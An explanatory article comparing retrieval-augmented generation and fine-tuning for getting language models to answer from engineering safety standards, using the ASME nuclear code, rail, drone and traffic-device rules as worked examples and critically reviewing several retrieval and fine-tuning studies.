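# Retrieval-augmented generation versus fine-tuning for putting safety standards into language models used in regulated engineering

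## What does it mean to put a safety standard into a language model?

Retrieval-augmented generation and fine-tuning are two ways to make a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answer from a chosen set of documents. With retrieval-augmented generation (retrieval, for short), software searches the documents each time someone asks a question and gives the model the passages it finds. With fine-tuning, developers train the model further beforehand, on the documents or on examples of the work.

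The difference matters to engineers in nuclear power, rail, aviation, road vehicles and construction, who must show that their work meets safety standards. A safety standard is a published document of requirements for a product, plant or process, and the term covers regulations and building codes as well as the publications of private standards bodies. These documents are hard to read. Russo, Bombini and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks*, built a retrieval system for engineers who work with the European train control specifications, one of which has 701 pages, with tables that continue across pages and diagrams that exist only as images.

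### The parts of a standard

Most standards have the same parts, though their layouts differ. A scope clause states what the document covers, and a set of definitions gives the meaning of its terms. The requirements follow in numbered clauses so that people can cite them exactly. A clause may exclude certain cases or incorporate other clauses by cross-reference. The actual limits are often in tables, notes and footnotes. The publisher issues a new edition every few years, with amendments in between.

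Standards also contain both normative text, which sets requirements and usually uses the word "shall", and informative text, which only explains or advises. Some fields have material that falls between the two. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) covers European drone rules, which an assessor has to read together with "acceptable means of compliance" (ways of meeting a rule that the authority has accepted in advance), guidance and national interpretations.

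US nuclear law shows how much can depend on these parts. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a private body, publishes the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, whose Section III contains the rules for building nuclear components. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.55a, makes it binding on water-cooled power reactors. As of July 2026, eCFR's *§ 50.55a Codes and standards*, the government's online text of the regulation, lists 89 editions and addenda of Section III, the oldest from 1963 and the newest from 2021. The list excludes the nonmandatory appendices. It includes the mandatory ones because they contain necessary information, according to the rulemaking notice excerpted in the database of NIST, the US standards institute.

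The regulation also bars designers from using certain provisions of Section III for welds with a leg shorter than 1.09 times the nominal wall thickness. One of these provisions is a footnote whose number and location change between editions. It is footnote 11 to a figure in the addenda of 1989 to 2003, footnote 13 to the same figure from the 2004 Edition to the 2010 Edition, and footnote 11 to a table from the 2011 Addenda on. Anyone who looks up footnote 11 in the 2007 Edition will therefore read the wrong footnote.

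Exceptions can nest in the same way. Engineers may use Subarticle NB-3600 for the seismic design of piping up to the 1993 Addenda, may not use it from the 1994 to the 2005 Addenda, and may use it again, under conditions, from the 2006 Addenda. Subarticle NB-3200 has a separate exception that begins within the 1994 to 2005 range. The regulation also adopts IEEE 603-1991, a standard for reactor safety systems, but none of the other standards that IEEE 603 refers to.

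### How a standard binds, and who signs

A standard such as the ASME code is legally binding only when a law, licence or contract adopts it, and whoever adopts it may change its effect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopts the ASME code by reference and adds its own conditions, so the full requirement is split between two documents from two publishers. An engineer who follows only the ASME text can still break the law. The edition that governs a particular plant, called its code of record, depends on the plant's history.

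Named people and organisations are responsible for compliance. In US nuclear power, the company that applies for or holds the licence must meet the conditions, and the NRC regulates it. Under EU rail law, whoever proposes a change to the railway must apply a common method of risk assessment and, if the change is significant, appoint an independent assessment body, as *AsBo Recommendation For Use Nr 02* (2023) from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) explains. That body judges from evidence whether the system is suitable to fulfil its safety requirements, a definition that ERA's *Recommendation For Use 01* takes from the regulation. The proposer must also prepare a written safety declaration, according to the Czech rail authority's page *The common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment*.

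*Document Retrieval Augmented Fine-Tuning (DRAFT) for safety-critical software assessments* (Bolton, Sheikhfathollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports that EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, also requires an assessor, who must be "independent of the project team" and organisationally separate from everyone else in the project. None of these duties can pass to a language model. Immordino and colleagues therefore limit their drone assistant to decision support and leave every conclusion to a human assessor, who then needs a way to check the assistant's output.

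### Weights, tokens and the context window

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often a single token, while a clause number such as NB-3683.4(c)(1) breaks into several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

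The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine those probabilities. Developers set them in training by running the model over a very large body of text and adjusting the weights, a little at a time, to make the token that came next more probable. After training the weights stay fixed, so the model doesn't change if ASME publishes a new edition the following month.

The context window is the largest number of tokens that the model can process at once. The instructions, the question, any documents and the answer must fit inside it. Some models now accept a million tokens or more, which is enough for a long standard but seldom for everything it refers to. Working systems often use much less. Immordino and colleagues cap the regulatory text for each question at about 12,000 characters, or roughly four printed pages.

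An answer therefore depends on the weights and on the text in the context window. The probability that a model with weights *W* gives a particular answer to a question is *p*(answer | question; *W*). Retrieval adds passages to the window and leaves the weights unchanged, giving *p*(answer | question, passages; *W*). Fine-tuning changes the weights to *W′* and adds no text, giving *p*(answer | question; *W′*). Developers can also do both.

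### One question, two methods

A pressurizer is the vessel that keeps a reactor's cooling water under pressure. It contains electric heaters, each inside a metal sheath. Suppose a designer working to the 2013 Edition of Section III asks, "May I use Subsection NH for a Type 316 stainless steel pressurizer heater sheath that reaches 950 °F in service?"

The correct answer is no, even though Subsection NH is titled "Class 1 Components in Elevated Temperature Service". Under paragraph (b)(1)(vi) of § 50.55a, designers may use Subsection NH, in every version from the 1995 Addenda to the 2013 Edition, only for Type 316 stainless steel pressurizer heater sheaths at service temperatures of 900 °F or less. The answer would be yes at 850 °F, but for any other component it would be no at every temperature.

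With retrieval, software splits the ASME code and the regulation into chunks of perhaps a paragraph or a page and indexes them before the designer asks a question. When the question comes in, a search program ranks the chunks by how well they match it and copies the best few into the prompt alongside it. If paragraph (b)(1)(vi) is among them, the prompt includes the 900 °F limit, and the model can answer no and cite the paragraph. If the search returns only pages of Subsection NH, which closely match the question's wording, the prompt contains no evidence against answering yes. To update the system, its owner replaces the documents and rebuilds the index.

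To fine-tune a model, developers continue training it on the text of the standard, or on questions with reference answers, until its weights fit that material. The model then receives the designer's question with no document attached, which researchers call closed-book answering. If training has linked Subsection NH, heater sheaths, 900 °F and the right range of editions, the model answers no. If the links are weak, it may give a limit of 800 °F or 1,000 °F in equally confident wording, and nobody can look up the relevant passage in the weights to check. Immordino and colleagues grant that fine-tuning can improve a model's use of terminology and its behaviour on a task. But they chose retrieval because a model's weights do not link a statement to a passage of the regulation, and because changing or undoing what the model has learned takes much more work than editing a collection of documents.

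### Three uses

How much each method helps depends on what the engineer wants to do. The simplest use is looking up a requirement. The answer is already in the text, but it may be spread across several places. The railway engineers who advised Russo and colleagues, for example, wanted a tool that could combine paragraphs from distant parts of a specification. When looking up a requirement, an engineer most needs the exact current wording. The system Russo and colleagues built displays the source chunks beside each answer so that the engineer can read them.

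Judging whether a design complies with a standard requires evidence about the design as well as the text of the standard. Bolton and colleagues work on this problem for railway software. For each question, their system searches the standard and the project's own documents separately, then puts both sets of results into one prompt. They wrote most of the 577 questions by rewording "shall" statements in the form "Does the user documentation contain evidence that...?" and added some from internal guidance. In an earlier version of the system, the model sometimes presented text from the standard as if it were evidence from the project.

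Answering 577 questions correctly would not amount to an assessment, because the assessor has to decide whether the team worked with enough rigour for the software's integrity level (1 to 4) and whether the people in each role were competent to fill it. Anyone can check a lookup by reading the clause, but checking a judgement about compliance requires understanding both the clause and the design.

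Another use is drafting compliance documents. In the drone assistant of Immordino and colleagues, the user describes a planned flight by choosing from fixed lists: whether the pilot keeps the aircraft in sight, what lies on the ground below, the type of airspace, and the classes of mass and altitude. The model returns one risk indicator at a time, with a value and an explanation, as a starting point for the written assessment. The indicators have to agree with one another, and the wording must not read like an approval. House style and vocabulary matter more in this use, and fine-tuning can help with both. Russo and colleagues planned their fine-tuning partly to match the terms and answer style their engineers expected. Omissions are a particular risk in drafts because a missing requirement leaves no wrong sentence for a reviewer to catch.

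### Four tests of an answer

Answers about standards go wrong in several ways, and an answer can pass any one of these tests while failing another.

1. Does the answer rest on the right clause? For the heater sheath that is paragraph (b)(1)(vi) of the regulation. An answer that cites only Subsection NH has missed it, since the 900 °F condition comes from the NRC and not from ASME.

2. Does it use the right edition? The condition on Subsection NH does not apply to the 2015 Edition or later ones. That is no general permission, because for the 2017, 2019 and 2021 Editions the regulation adopts subsections NB to NG only, and NH is no longer on the list. Researchers can slip here as well. Bolton and colleagues took their "shall" statements from EN 50128 but searched EN 50716, the standard that replaced it, so wherever a requirement changed between the two, the question and the text will not match.

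3. Does it apply the clause correctly to the case? A model could quote paragraph (b)(1)(vi) word for word, observe that the part is indeed a Type 316 heater sheath in a pressurizer, and tell the designer to go ahead, having passed over the 950 °F. This is a misapplied clause: a genuine provision, correctly quoted, that does not govern the case or that comes without a condition that changes the result. Immordino and colleagues warn that omitted or misapplied conditions can damage the credibility of a safety assessment. The error is hard to catch because the citation is real and the quotation is accurate.

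4. Can a person check the source? The answer should name the document, the edition and the clause, and preferably show the passage. A bare "no" is correct for the heater sheath, but the engineer who has to sign can do nothing with it. Checking also takes access to the text. The eCFR is free to read online, although it is not the official legal edition of the regulations, while a reader who needs the ASME code itself must obtain it from ASME or inspect it at the NRC or the National Archives.

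## How does retrieval find a clause, and how does it miss one?

A clause can inform the answer only if it reaches the prompt. Several programs handle it on the way, some during indexing and the rest after someone asks a question. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues built retrieval systems for researchers, students and biomedical questions. Their paper, *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024), describes three ways the right passage can fail to reach the prompt: it was never in the collection, it ranked too low, or the search returned it but a later step left it out. In the heater-sheath example, any of these failures would leave paragraph (b)(1)(vi) and its 900 °F limit out of the prompt.

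### From PDF to chunks

Most standards come as PDF files. A PDF records where each character sits on the page, but often not which characters make up a clause, a table row or a footnote, so parsing software has to infer this. Russo and colleagues' rail system turns every page into an image, and a layout model labels each block as a title, a table or running text. A script removes page numbers and other clutter. The developers discarded diagrams because, in early 2024, the small models that could run on the company's own computers did not interpret images well enough.

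If the parser loses a number, no later step in the pipeline can recover it. In *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval*, de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2026) therefore treat text extraction as a step that limits the quality of every later one. They built their system at Ontario Power Generation to search filings to the province's energy regulator. The filings are not safety standards, but they also mix text, tables and charts.

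Chunk size is a compromise, because small chunks may not contain a whole answer and large ones bring in irrelevant text. Russo and colleagues cut their specifications into chunks of 1,000 characters, each repeating the last 200 characters of the one before, so that a short sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one of them. Ontario Power Generation uses chunks of 500 to 800 tokens, roughly two to three times as long.

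### Matching by meaning and by words

Dense search compares meanings. An embedding model converts the question into a list of several hundred numbers, *q*, and each chunk into another, *c*. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, *q* · *c* / (|*q*| |*c*|), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. A question about "the metal cover of a heater" can therefore match a clause on heater sheaths, although the only content word they share is "heater".

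The same tolerance is a weakness with technical names. *Agentic Hybrid RAG for Evidence-Grounded Muon Collider Analysis* (2026), which covers physics papers, warns that dense search may do badly on rare acronyms and on new terms that seldom appeared in the embedding model's training data. Clause numbers probably have a similar problem. NB-3200 and NB-3600 differ by one character, and their embeddings are likely to be close, but the regulation has separate exceptions for them.

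Sparse search counts words. Its standard formula is BM25, which Immordino and colleagues run alongside dense search in their drone assistant:

score = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f* (*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁ (1 − *b* + *b* × *L* / *L*avg))

The sum runs over the words *t* of the question. IDF(*t*) is a weight that is larger for words found in few chunks, so "sheath" should count for more than "temperature". The word occurs *f* times in the chunk, and *L* / *L*avg is the chunk's length relative to the average. The constant *b* sets the penalty for long chunks, and *k*₁ limits the effect of repetition. With *k*₁ = 1.5 and a chunk of average length, a word that occurs once contributes its weight. Two occurrences contribute 1.43 times the weight and ten contribute 2.17 times, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.5.

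BM25 works well when the question contains an exact identifier. *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* (2025) gives the example of class names in software, and clause numbers are similar identifiers. But BM25 does not match synonyms, and its results depend on how the software splits text into words. The splitting rule in *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) keeps only strings that begin with a letter, which suits the function names in that study. It would reduce the clause number NB-3683.4(c)(1) to "nb" and "c".

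### Combining the scores

Since the two searches fail on different questions, many systems use both and add the results:

hybrid score = *a* × dense similarity + (1 − *a*) × normalised BM25

BM25 scores have no fixed upper limit, so software first rescales them to run from 0 to 1. A common method subtracts the lowest score for that question from each score, then divides by the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The weight *a* sets how much similarity in meaning counts relative to exact word matches.

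Suppose *a* is 0.75 and an engineer's question contains a clause number. Clause A is about the right topic but lacks the number, and scores 0.80 for dense similarity and 0.20 for BM25. Clause B contains the number and scores 0.70 and 0.90.

- Clause A: 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65
- Clause B: 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.75

The clause with the exact term ranks first, even though meaning gets three quarters of the weight. Clause A would rank first only if *a* were above 0.875. No single value of *a* suits every system. The power-system study used the value that found the most correct items on a set of development questions, which was 0.7 for one ranking method and 0.4 for another.

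Immordino and colleagues avoid the choice with reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the scores and uses only each chunk's rank in the two lists. Each list adds 1 / (60 + rank) to a chunk's total. A chunk that ranks third in the dense search and first in BM25 gets 1/63 + 1/61, or about 0.032, while one that ranks first and twentieth gets about 0.029. The method needs no rescaling, but it ignores how far apart the original scores were.

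### Reranking and the prompt

An embedding model processes each chunk before anyone asks a question, so it cannot take the question into account. A reranker, usually a cross-encoder, processes the question and one chunk together and scores the chunk's relevance. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) describes this method as more accurate than comparing embeddings. It is too slow for a whole library, so developers apply it to a shortlist. In *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026), a study of documents that mix text and tables, hybrid search supplies 50 candidates and the reranker keeps 10. Even a very good reranker would miss a clause that hybrid search ranked 51st.

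The last step puts the remaining chunks into the prompt with the question and the instructions. At Ontario Power Generation, they came to between 15,000 and 25,000 tokens. Developers can include more chunks, or even a whole document, to try to catch a missing clause, but de Costa and colleagues found that extra text raised cost and delay and made the relevant facts harder for the model to use.

### Why standards are hard to search

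*Exploring Structural Complexity in Normative RAG with Graph-based approaches* (2026), a study of telecommunications standards published by the European institute ETSI, attributes the difficulty of retrieval to dense cross-references, partly structured text, and formal, specialized vocabulary. Each interferes with a particular step of the pipeline.

Cutting a document into chunks separates requirements from the text that governs them. A chunk from the middle of Subsection NH may give a stress limit without the subsection's title, scope or definitions. The search ranks the chunk on its own words, and the model receives a limit with no indication of which components it applies to. Developers can reduce this problem by attaching the headings to every chunk, but the definitions will still be missing.

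An exception to a clause may be in another clause or another document. Paragraph (b)(1)(vi) of the regulation refers to Subsection NH of the ASME code, but the code doesn't refer back, so a designer who starts from the code has no reference to follow to the paragraph. Software that only follows references from Subsection NH would miss the paragraph for the same reason. To find it, the software would have to record links in both directions.

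The tables and figures that contain many of the limits may share no words with the question. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents*, describe a common form of this problem in reactor safety reports, where a drawing and the text that mentions it are on different pages. Their software detects phrases such as "Figure 5.1-1" and attaches the figure to the section that mentions it.

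Acronyms are a simpler problem. If an engineer types "ECCS" and the clause says "emergency core cooling system", BM25 finds no match, and dense search succeeds only if the embedding model has learned that the two terms mean the same thing. Jeon and colleagues expand each query with words from its first three results, which can supply the missing name if at least one of those results contains both forms.

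### Three releases of a rail system

Russo and colleagues ran into most of these problems in practice. Their system covers three specifications from UNISIG, the industry consortium that develops the European train control specifications. In three rounds, five engineers who knew nothing about the system's design rated its answers from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

The first release used dense search alone. The testers gave the lowest rating to 44% of the answers and the highest to 23%. They noticed that the model tended to invent meanings for acronyms when the search returned poor passages.

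The developers added BM25 to dense search in the second release, after a test on questions for which annotators had recorded the one correct chunk. The system retrieved about three chunks per question, and the developers checked whether the correct one was among them. The combined search did better than dense search alone on every measure, with both embedding models tested. The developers kept the older embedding model because the newer one did slightly worse.

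Long tables and scattered answers still caused problems. In the third release, each table became its own chunk, with its caption and a short overview written by hand. The share of answers with the highest rating rose from 39% to 62%, and the share with the lowest fell from 30% to 15%.

The published average ratings for the three releases are 1.25, 2.69 and 3.21, but the published shares give about 2.2 for the first, so the first improvement was much smaller than it looks. The ratings also cannot show how much of the gain came from better search, because the second release had a new prompt that told the model to reason step by step, and the third used a different language model. The test of the search on its own is clearer evidence for adding BM25.

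After the third round, very long tables remained a problem, and so did questions whose answers the engineer has to infer from several distant passages. Rephrasing the question did not always help.

### Following the references: RegulaRAG

In *Think Inside the Chunk*, Zolfaghari, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) handle scattered requirements by collecting the referenced text before the search begins. Their system, RegulaRAG, uses UN Regulation No. 152 to write test scenarios for automatic emergency braking in cars.

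1. Software converts the PDF to text and turns each paragraph number, such as 5.2.1.4, into a heading.
2. It cuts the text into chunks and notes which paragraphs and tables each chunk refers to.
3. It follows those references, and the references inside them, up to 50 items per chunk. If a chunk points to paragraph 6.6 and that points to 6.3.2, the chunk gains both.
4. It computes an embedding for the chunk together with everything it has gained. A question can then match a chunk through its table, even if the chunk's own words are a poor match.
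5. After the search, it removes duplicates and puts the passages back in the order of the regulation.

The regulation requires tests at 20, 42 and 60 km/h, and the braking-speed table gives the highest impact speed allowed at each. A page break splits the table after the 42 km/h row, so the converter produces two separate tables. A system that retrieves only the first lacks the limit for the 60 km/h test, which is 35 km/h for a stationary target. RegulaRAG looks for the words "the following table" and joins all the table fragments directly after them.

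The researchers wrote 59 reference scenarios by hand: 24 with a stationary car ahead, 15 with a moving car and 20 with a pedestrian. A generated scenario had to match a reference closely in wording and was penalized for wrong numbers or the wrong vehicle load. They tested six methods with three language models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-chat and Llama 3.3, all much less capable than current models.

Their main measure, the "Meta-Score", is the average F1 score over the three kinds of scenario minus the standard deviation. F1 normally balances correct results found against wrong results produced. In the researchers' version, however, surplus wrong scenarios do not lower the score, so one can calculate from the F1 scores how many reference scenarios each method reproduced.

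| Method | Stationary-car scenarios reproduced by GPT-4o, of 24 | Average F1, three models | Average Meta-Score, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegulaRAG | 15 | 90.9 | 82.99 |
| HippoRAG (a graph of entities and relations) | 11 | 76.8 | 55.75 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 11 | 67.4 | 43.53 |
| BM25 and dense search | 9 | 78.7 | 56.71 |
| No retrieval | 3 | 80.5 | 57.94 |
| Plain dense search | 1 | 50.6 | 8.88 |

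RegulaRAG comes first on all three measures, but its lead is much smaller in average F1 than in Meta-Score, which falls sharply when results are uneven. Plain dense search used the same embedding model and the same basic chunking method, so RegulaRAG's advantage over it comes from following references and reassembling the text.

Surprisingly, the models did better on average with no retrieval, given only the instructions and one example scenario, than with any of the other four search methods. They may have learned parts of this public regulation in training, and the pedestrian scenarios were easy. Badly chosen passages also did harm. DeepSeek-chat reproduced 14 of the 24 stationary-car scenarios with no documents and none with plain dense search.

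Zolfaghari and colleagues ran each combination once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also chose the chunk size and the number of retrieved chunks by testing their own system, RegulaRAG, with GPT-4o on the stationary-car scenarios. They then gave the rival search methods the same number of chunks, which may have favoured RegulaRAG.

A further test expanded the collection from one UN regulation to eight. RegulaRAG's F1 fell to 82.35, while HippoRAG's stayed between 97 and 100. However, HippoRAG used nearly 500,000 tokens and took more than 200 seconds, while RegulaRAG used 14,000 to 25,000 tokens and took less than a minute. A company with hundreds of standards would have far more near-matches than this test did.

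### A graph of the whole standard: GEMS-RAG

Azad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEMS-RAG*, go further and record the structure of the entire *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the US standard for road signs, signals and markings. Their knowledge graph has 8,240 nodes, which stand for parts, chapters, sections, chunks, figures, tables and devices such as the STOP sign. Its 18,245 links record relations such as "contains", "cites" and "depicts".

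The manual labels its text by how binding it is: a Standard is mandatory, Guidance is a recommendation, an Option is a permission, and Support is information only. GEMS-RAG gives these weights of 1.20, 1.00, 0.90 and 0.70, so that mandatory text ranks higher when passages are otherwise similar. Its first score adds four things: the fused ranks from dense and sparse search, the chunk's closeness in the graph to anything the question names, the weight for the type of text, and a bonus if the question mentions the chunk's part, chapter or section. Closeness is 1 / (1 + *d*), where *d* is the number of links between the chunk and the named item.

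A cross-encoder then chooses the final six chunks from about 40 candidates, using only the question and each chunk's text. The weights therefore affect which chunks reach the cross-encoder but not how it ranks them, and an advisory chunk can still rank above a mandatory one. The language model does receive each chunk's label along with its text.

The system handles figures separately from text. Software finds each figure by its caption and cuts it out of the page. When a question seems to need a picture, a model selects up to four figures or tables to send with the text. After the model answers, software checks that every cited section, figure and table exists in the graph.

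#### The test and its results

The benchmark has 150 questions: 60 on text, 30 on tables, 30 on figures and 30 that mix them. Thirty of the questions, such as how much a STOP sign is guaranteed to reduce crashes, have no answer in the manual. The researchers tested 12 models with the same search.

For 86.7% to 88.0% of the questions, at least one of the first five chunks was relevant. Overall, less than half of the retrieved text was relevant, so the models had to find the evidence among a larger amount of irrelevant text. Any chunk from the right page or section counted as relevant, so both figures overstate relevance.

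The 93.3% "evidence sufficiency" is weaker than its name suggests, because it requires only one relevant chunk, one required page among the first four, or one required figure or table. One question asks for the minimum height of a rural road sign (Section 2A.15) and its distance from the road (Section 2A.16). A search that found only the height would count as sufficient. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a tool for diagnosing retrieval errors, uses a stricter test and reports a miss when less than 70% of the evidence sentences are among the top results. A search that found nine of a rule's ten sentences would still pass, even if the missing sentence contained the exception.

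Claude Fable 5 did best, earning full credit on 80.0% of the questions. Full credit required a perfect score for correctness, completeness, faithfulness to the evidence and citation. The model earned it on 29 of the 30 questions that the manual doesn't answer and on 91 of the 120 that it does (75.8%). Most of the lost points were for missing definitions, exceptions, quantities, thresholds or citations, while the main conclusion was usually right. Azad and colleagues also compared GEMS-RAG with BM25 and two other retrieval systems, and its full-credit rate was 48 to 50 percentage points above the best of the three.

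They then removed parts of the system one at a time to see what each contributed:

| Version | Retrieval (of 25) | Overall (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 19.35 | 88.08 |
| Without the figure filter | 19.59 | 88.06 |
| Without the bonus for named sections | 19.59 | 87.86 |
| Without the reranker | 17.78 | 83.43 |

Only the reranker made a clear difference. The table does not include a version without the graph or one without the weights for mandatory text, the two features most specific to standards, so their contributions are unknown.

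The grading has weaknesses too. GPT-5.6 graded the answers after helping to build the benchmark and review the evidence. The researchers accepted its grades without a human check whenever its reported confidence exceeded 50%. Claude Fable 5 audited the grades of the ablation tests, but it had also written the answers. Azad and colleagues acknowledge that a person who knows the manual should check a sample. The totals for the 150 questions also include 30 that the researchers had set aside for adjusting the prompts and the search.

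### Searching more than once

All the systems described so far search once. If the results don't include the right clause, the model can't search again, and de Costa and colleagues point out that the same question will always produce the same chunks. In a later version of their system, the model itself runs the searches. It rewords the query, limits it to particular exhibits or years, looks at about five chunks at a time, and opens a whole document when the chunks point to it. Complex tasks typically take 10 to 20 minutes, and some up to an hour.

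Another approach is to choose documents from short descriptions and then search inside each one for passages. Balu, Geissler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG*, did this for a self-driving system, choosing three documents at a time from a collection that included ISO 26262 and other automotive standards. Their software retrieved more relevant passages than ordinary retrieval. But on 58 questions, GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, gave answers about as similar to the experts' answers with this method as with no documents. The similarity measure was also crude, because answers with useful extra detail about the vehicle's other sensors scored about the same as generic ones.

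Jeon and colleagues provide stronger evidence that repeated search helps. Their system searches two chapters (512 pages) of the safety report for a NuScale reactor. The report is the designer's account of the plant, not a standard, but reviewers have to check it against the regulations. The system keeps the report's hierarchy of chapters and sections instead of cutting the text into chunks. A model lists the contents of a section, opens a passage or runs a BM25 search, then decides whether it has enough evidence. It can do this up to four times.

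On questions that rely on a single piece of evidence, showing the model the table of contents first raised the share of needed evidence it found from 45% to 89%. The system answered 81.5% of 200 questions correctly. A version that had the same document tree and tools, but chose each step without regard to the evidence collected so far, answered 43.5% correctly. RAPTOR, the best conventional system, searches a tree of summaries. It answered 75.5% correctly, 6 points below the full system, a gap small enough to be chance.

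These figures are weak evidence of how well a system judges compliance. The correct answer was "yes" for 98% of the 65 questions that asked for a judgement, because a safety report describes a design that its authors consider compliant. A system that always answered "yes" would therefore have answered nearly all of them correctly.

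## What does a model learn when it is fine-tuned on a standard?

A fine-tuned model produces a requirement from its weights rather than from retrieved text, so a clause cannot be missed in retrieval. How well the model does this depends on the kind of text it was trained on, how often the clause appeared, and how many different wordings it appeared in.

### Plain text and worked examples

In continued pretraining, developers train the model on the documents themselves, using the same procedure as in its original training, and nobody has to label the text. For the heater sheath, the training text would include paragraph (b)(1)(vi) as the government publishes it.

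In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with the output the developers want. The pair might be the designer's question about 950 °F and the answer "No, the limit is 900 °F", or a clause and a computer program that checks compliance with it. Aqib, Hamza and colleagues built such a dataset from the National Building Code of Canada and trained several models on it (*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering*, 2025).

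Both methods adjust the weights to reduce the same quantity, the next-token loss:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁; *W*)

Here *x* is the input, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* of the target text, and the sum is over all the target tokens. In continued pretraining there is no separate input, and every token of the document is a target. With natural logarithms, a target token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69.

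### A wrong number costs little

The loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, not on how far off the alternatives are. *From Pixels to Feelings* (2025) describes an example in which the correct token is 2 and predictions of 1 and 9 give the same loss.

The fine-tuning loss also gives a safety limit no more weight than any other word. Suppose the target is a 40-token answer that contains "900" as a single token. One version of the model gives 900 a probability of 0.5 and 800 a probability of 0.4, so its most likely answer is correct. Another version reverses these probabilities, so its most likely answer is wrong. The loss on that token is 0.69 for the first version and 0.92 for the second, a difference of less than 0.006 per token when averaged over the whole answer. The same shift in probability between "over" and "above" would change the loss by the same amount, although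 the choice between those words wouldn't matter to a designer.

Researchers have tried to fix this with losses that account for numerical distance, as in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026). *HouseholdBench* (2026), which trains models to predict households' economic behaviour, added such a loss term to ordinary fine-tuning. The models predicted numbers and probabilities better, with about 1% more computation.

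However, distance from the correct value is the wrong measure of error for much of a standard. A limit of 890 °F is closer to the correct value than 500 °F, but it is still wrong, and a reader is less likely to notice. Distance is meaningless for clause references. The numbers of footnotes 11 and 13 are close, but in the 2007 Edition of Section III only one of them is the footnote that the regulation restricts.

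### Training a small part of the model

A model's weights are arranged in large matrices. One that turns 4,096 numbers into another 4,096 has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin ones:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

At rank 16, *A* reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16, and *B* expands those 16 back to 4,096. Together, the two matrices have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 entries, which is 0.8% of the number in *W*. A model with 32 layers and four such matrices in each would have 16.8 million trained entries, as many as one of the original matrices. Software usually multiplies *BA* by a fixed scaling factor. As *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) notes, developers can merge the result into *W* after training, so the model runs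 no slower than before.

The saving reduces quality. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA on five models of about 3 billion parameters in *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*. The task was to turn Singapore's building rules into code. Full fine-tuning generally did best, LoRA did slightly worse, and QLoRA, which also compresses the frozen weights to four bits each, did worst.

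### Why a model forgets a clause it has read

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that small models could hold about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 14 billion bits. The 701-page rail specification from the first section, at perhaps 3,000 characters a page, comes to about 17 million bits uncompressed, so storage space is not the obstacle.

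However, the models in that experiment reached two bits per parameter only after training on each piece of knowledge 1,000 times. Well-known facts easily get that much repetition, and the paper estimates that one pass through a large web crawl might present the capital of the United States a million times. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024), the number of facts a model could hold kept rising until about 1,000 passes over the training data, and rare facts were hard to memorise. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) likewise relates a model's recall of a fact to the model's size and how often the topic appears.

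Standards are close to the worst case for fine-tuning because their drafters avoid repetition. A requirement usually appears once, and other clauses refer to it by number. The heater-sheath condition, for example, appears only once in each copy of the regulation.

Training the model on the same text many times does not solve the problem either. The model can learn to continue the exact sentence without being able to answer a question about it in other words. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as overfitting to surface forms. For example, a designer's question about a "heater jacket at 950" shares very little wording with the paragraph.

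### Rewriting the source thousands of times

Developers therefore use another language model to rewrite the source in many ways, then train on the rewrites. Tang and colleagues use seven fixed prompts to generate the key concepts, a mind map, the implications of the text, questions and answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation.

The test used 200 short Wikipedia passages, 974 questions and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Before training, the model answered 31.3% of the questions correctly without the passages. After training on 3,200 rewrites of each passage, it answered 91.3% correctly without them, practically the same as the 91.4% it scored when given the passages. On short factual questions, training can therefore match retrieval that always finds the right passage.

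The rewrites came to 120 million tokens, about 4,000 times the length of the source. With only five rewrites per passage, as in an earlier method, accuracy was 58.2%. If the rail specification has 600 tokens a page, rewriting it at the same ratio would produce about 1.7 billion tokens.

Most of the gain came from the amount of rewriting rather than the design of the prompts. At 120 million tokens, plain paraphrases reached 86.9%, and question-answer pairs alone reached 89.6%. Variety also mattered. A rival method, which used reinforcement learning to train the rewriting model, produced increasingly repetitive rewrites and stalled at 74.2%.

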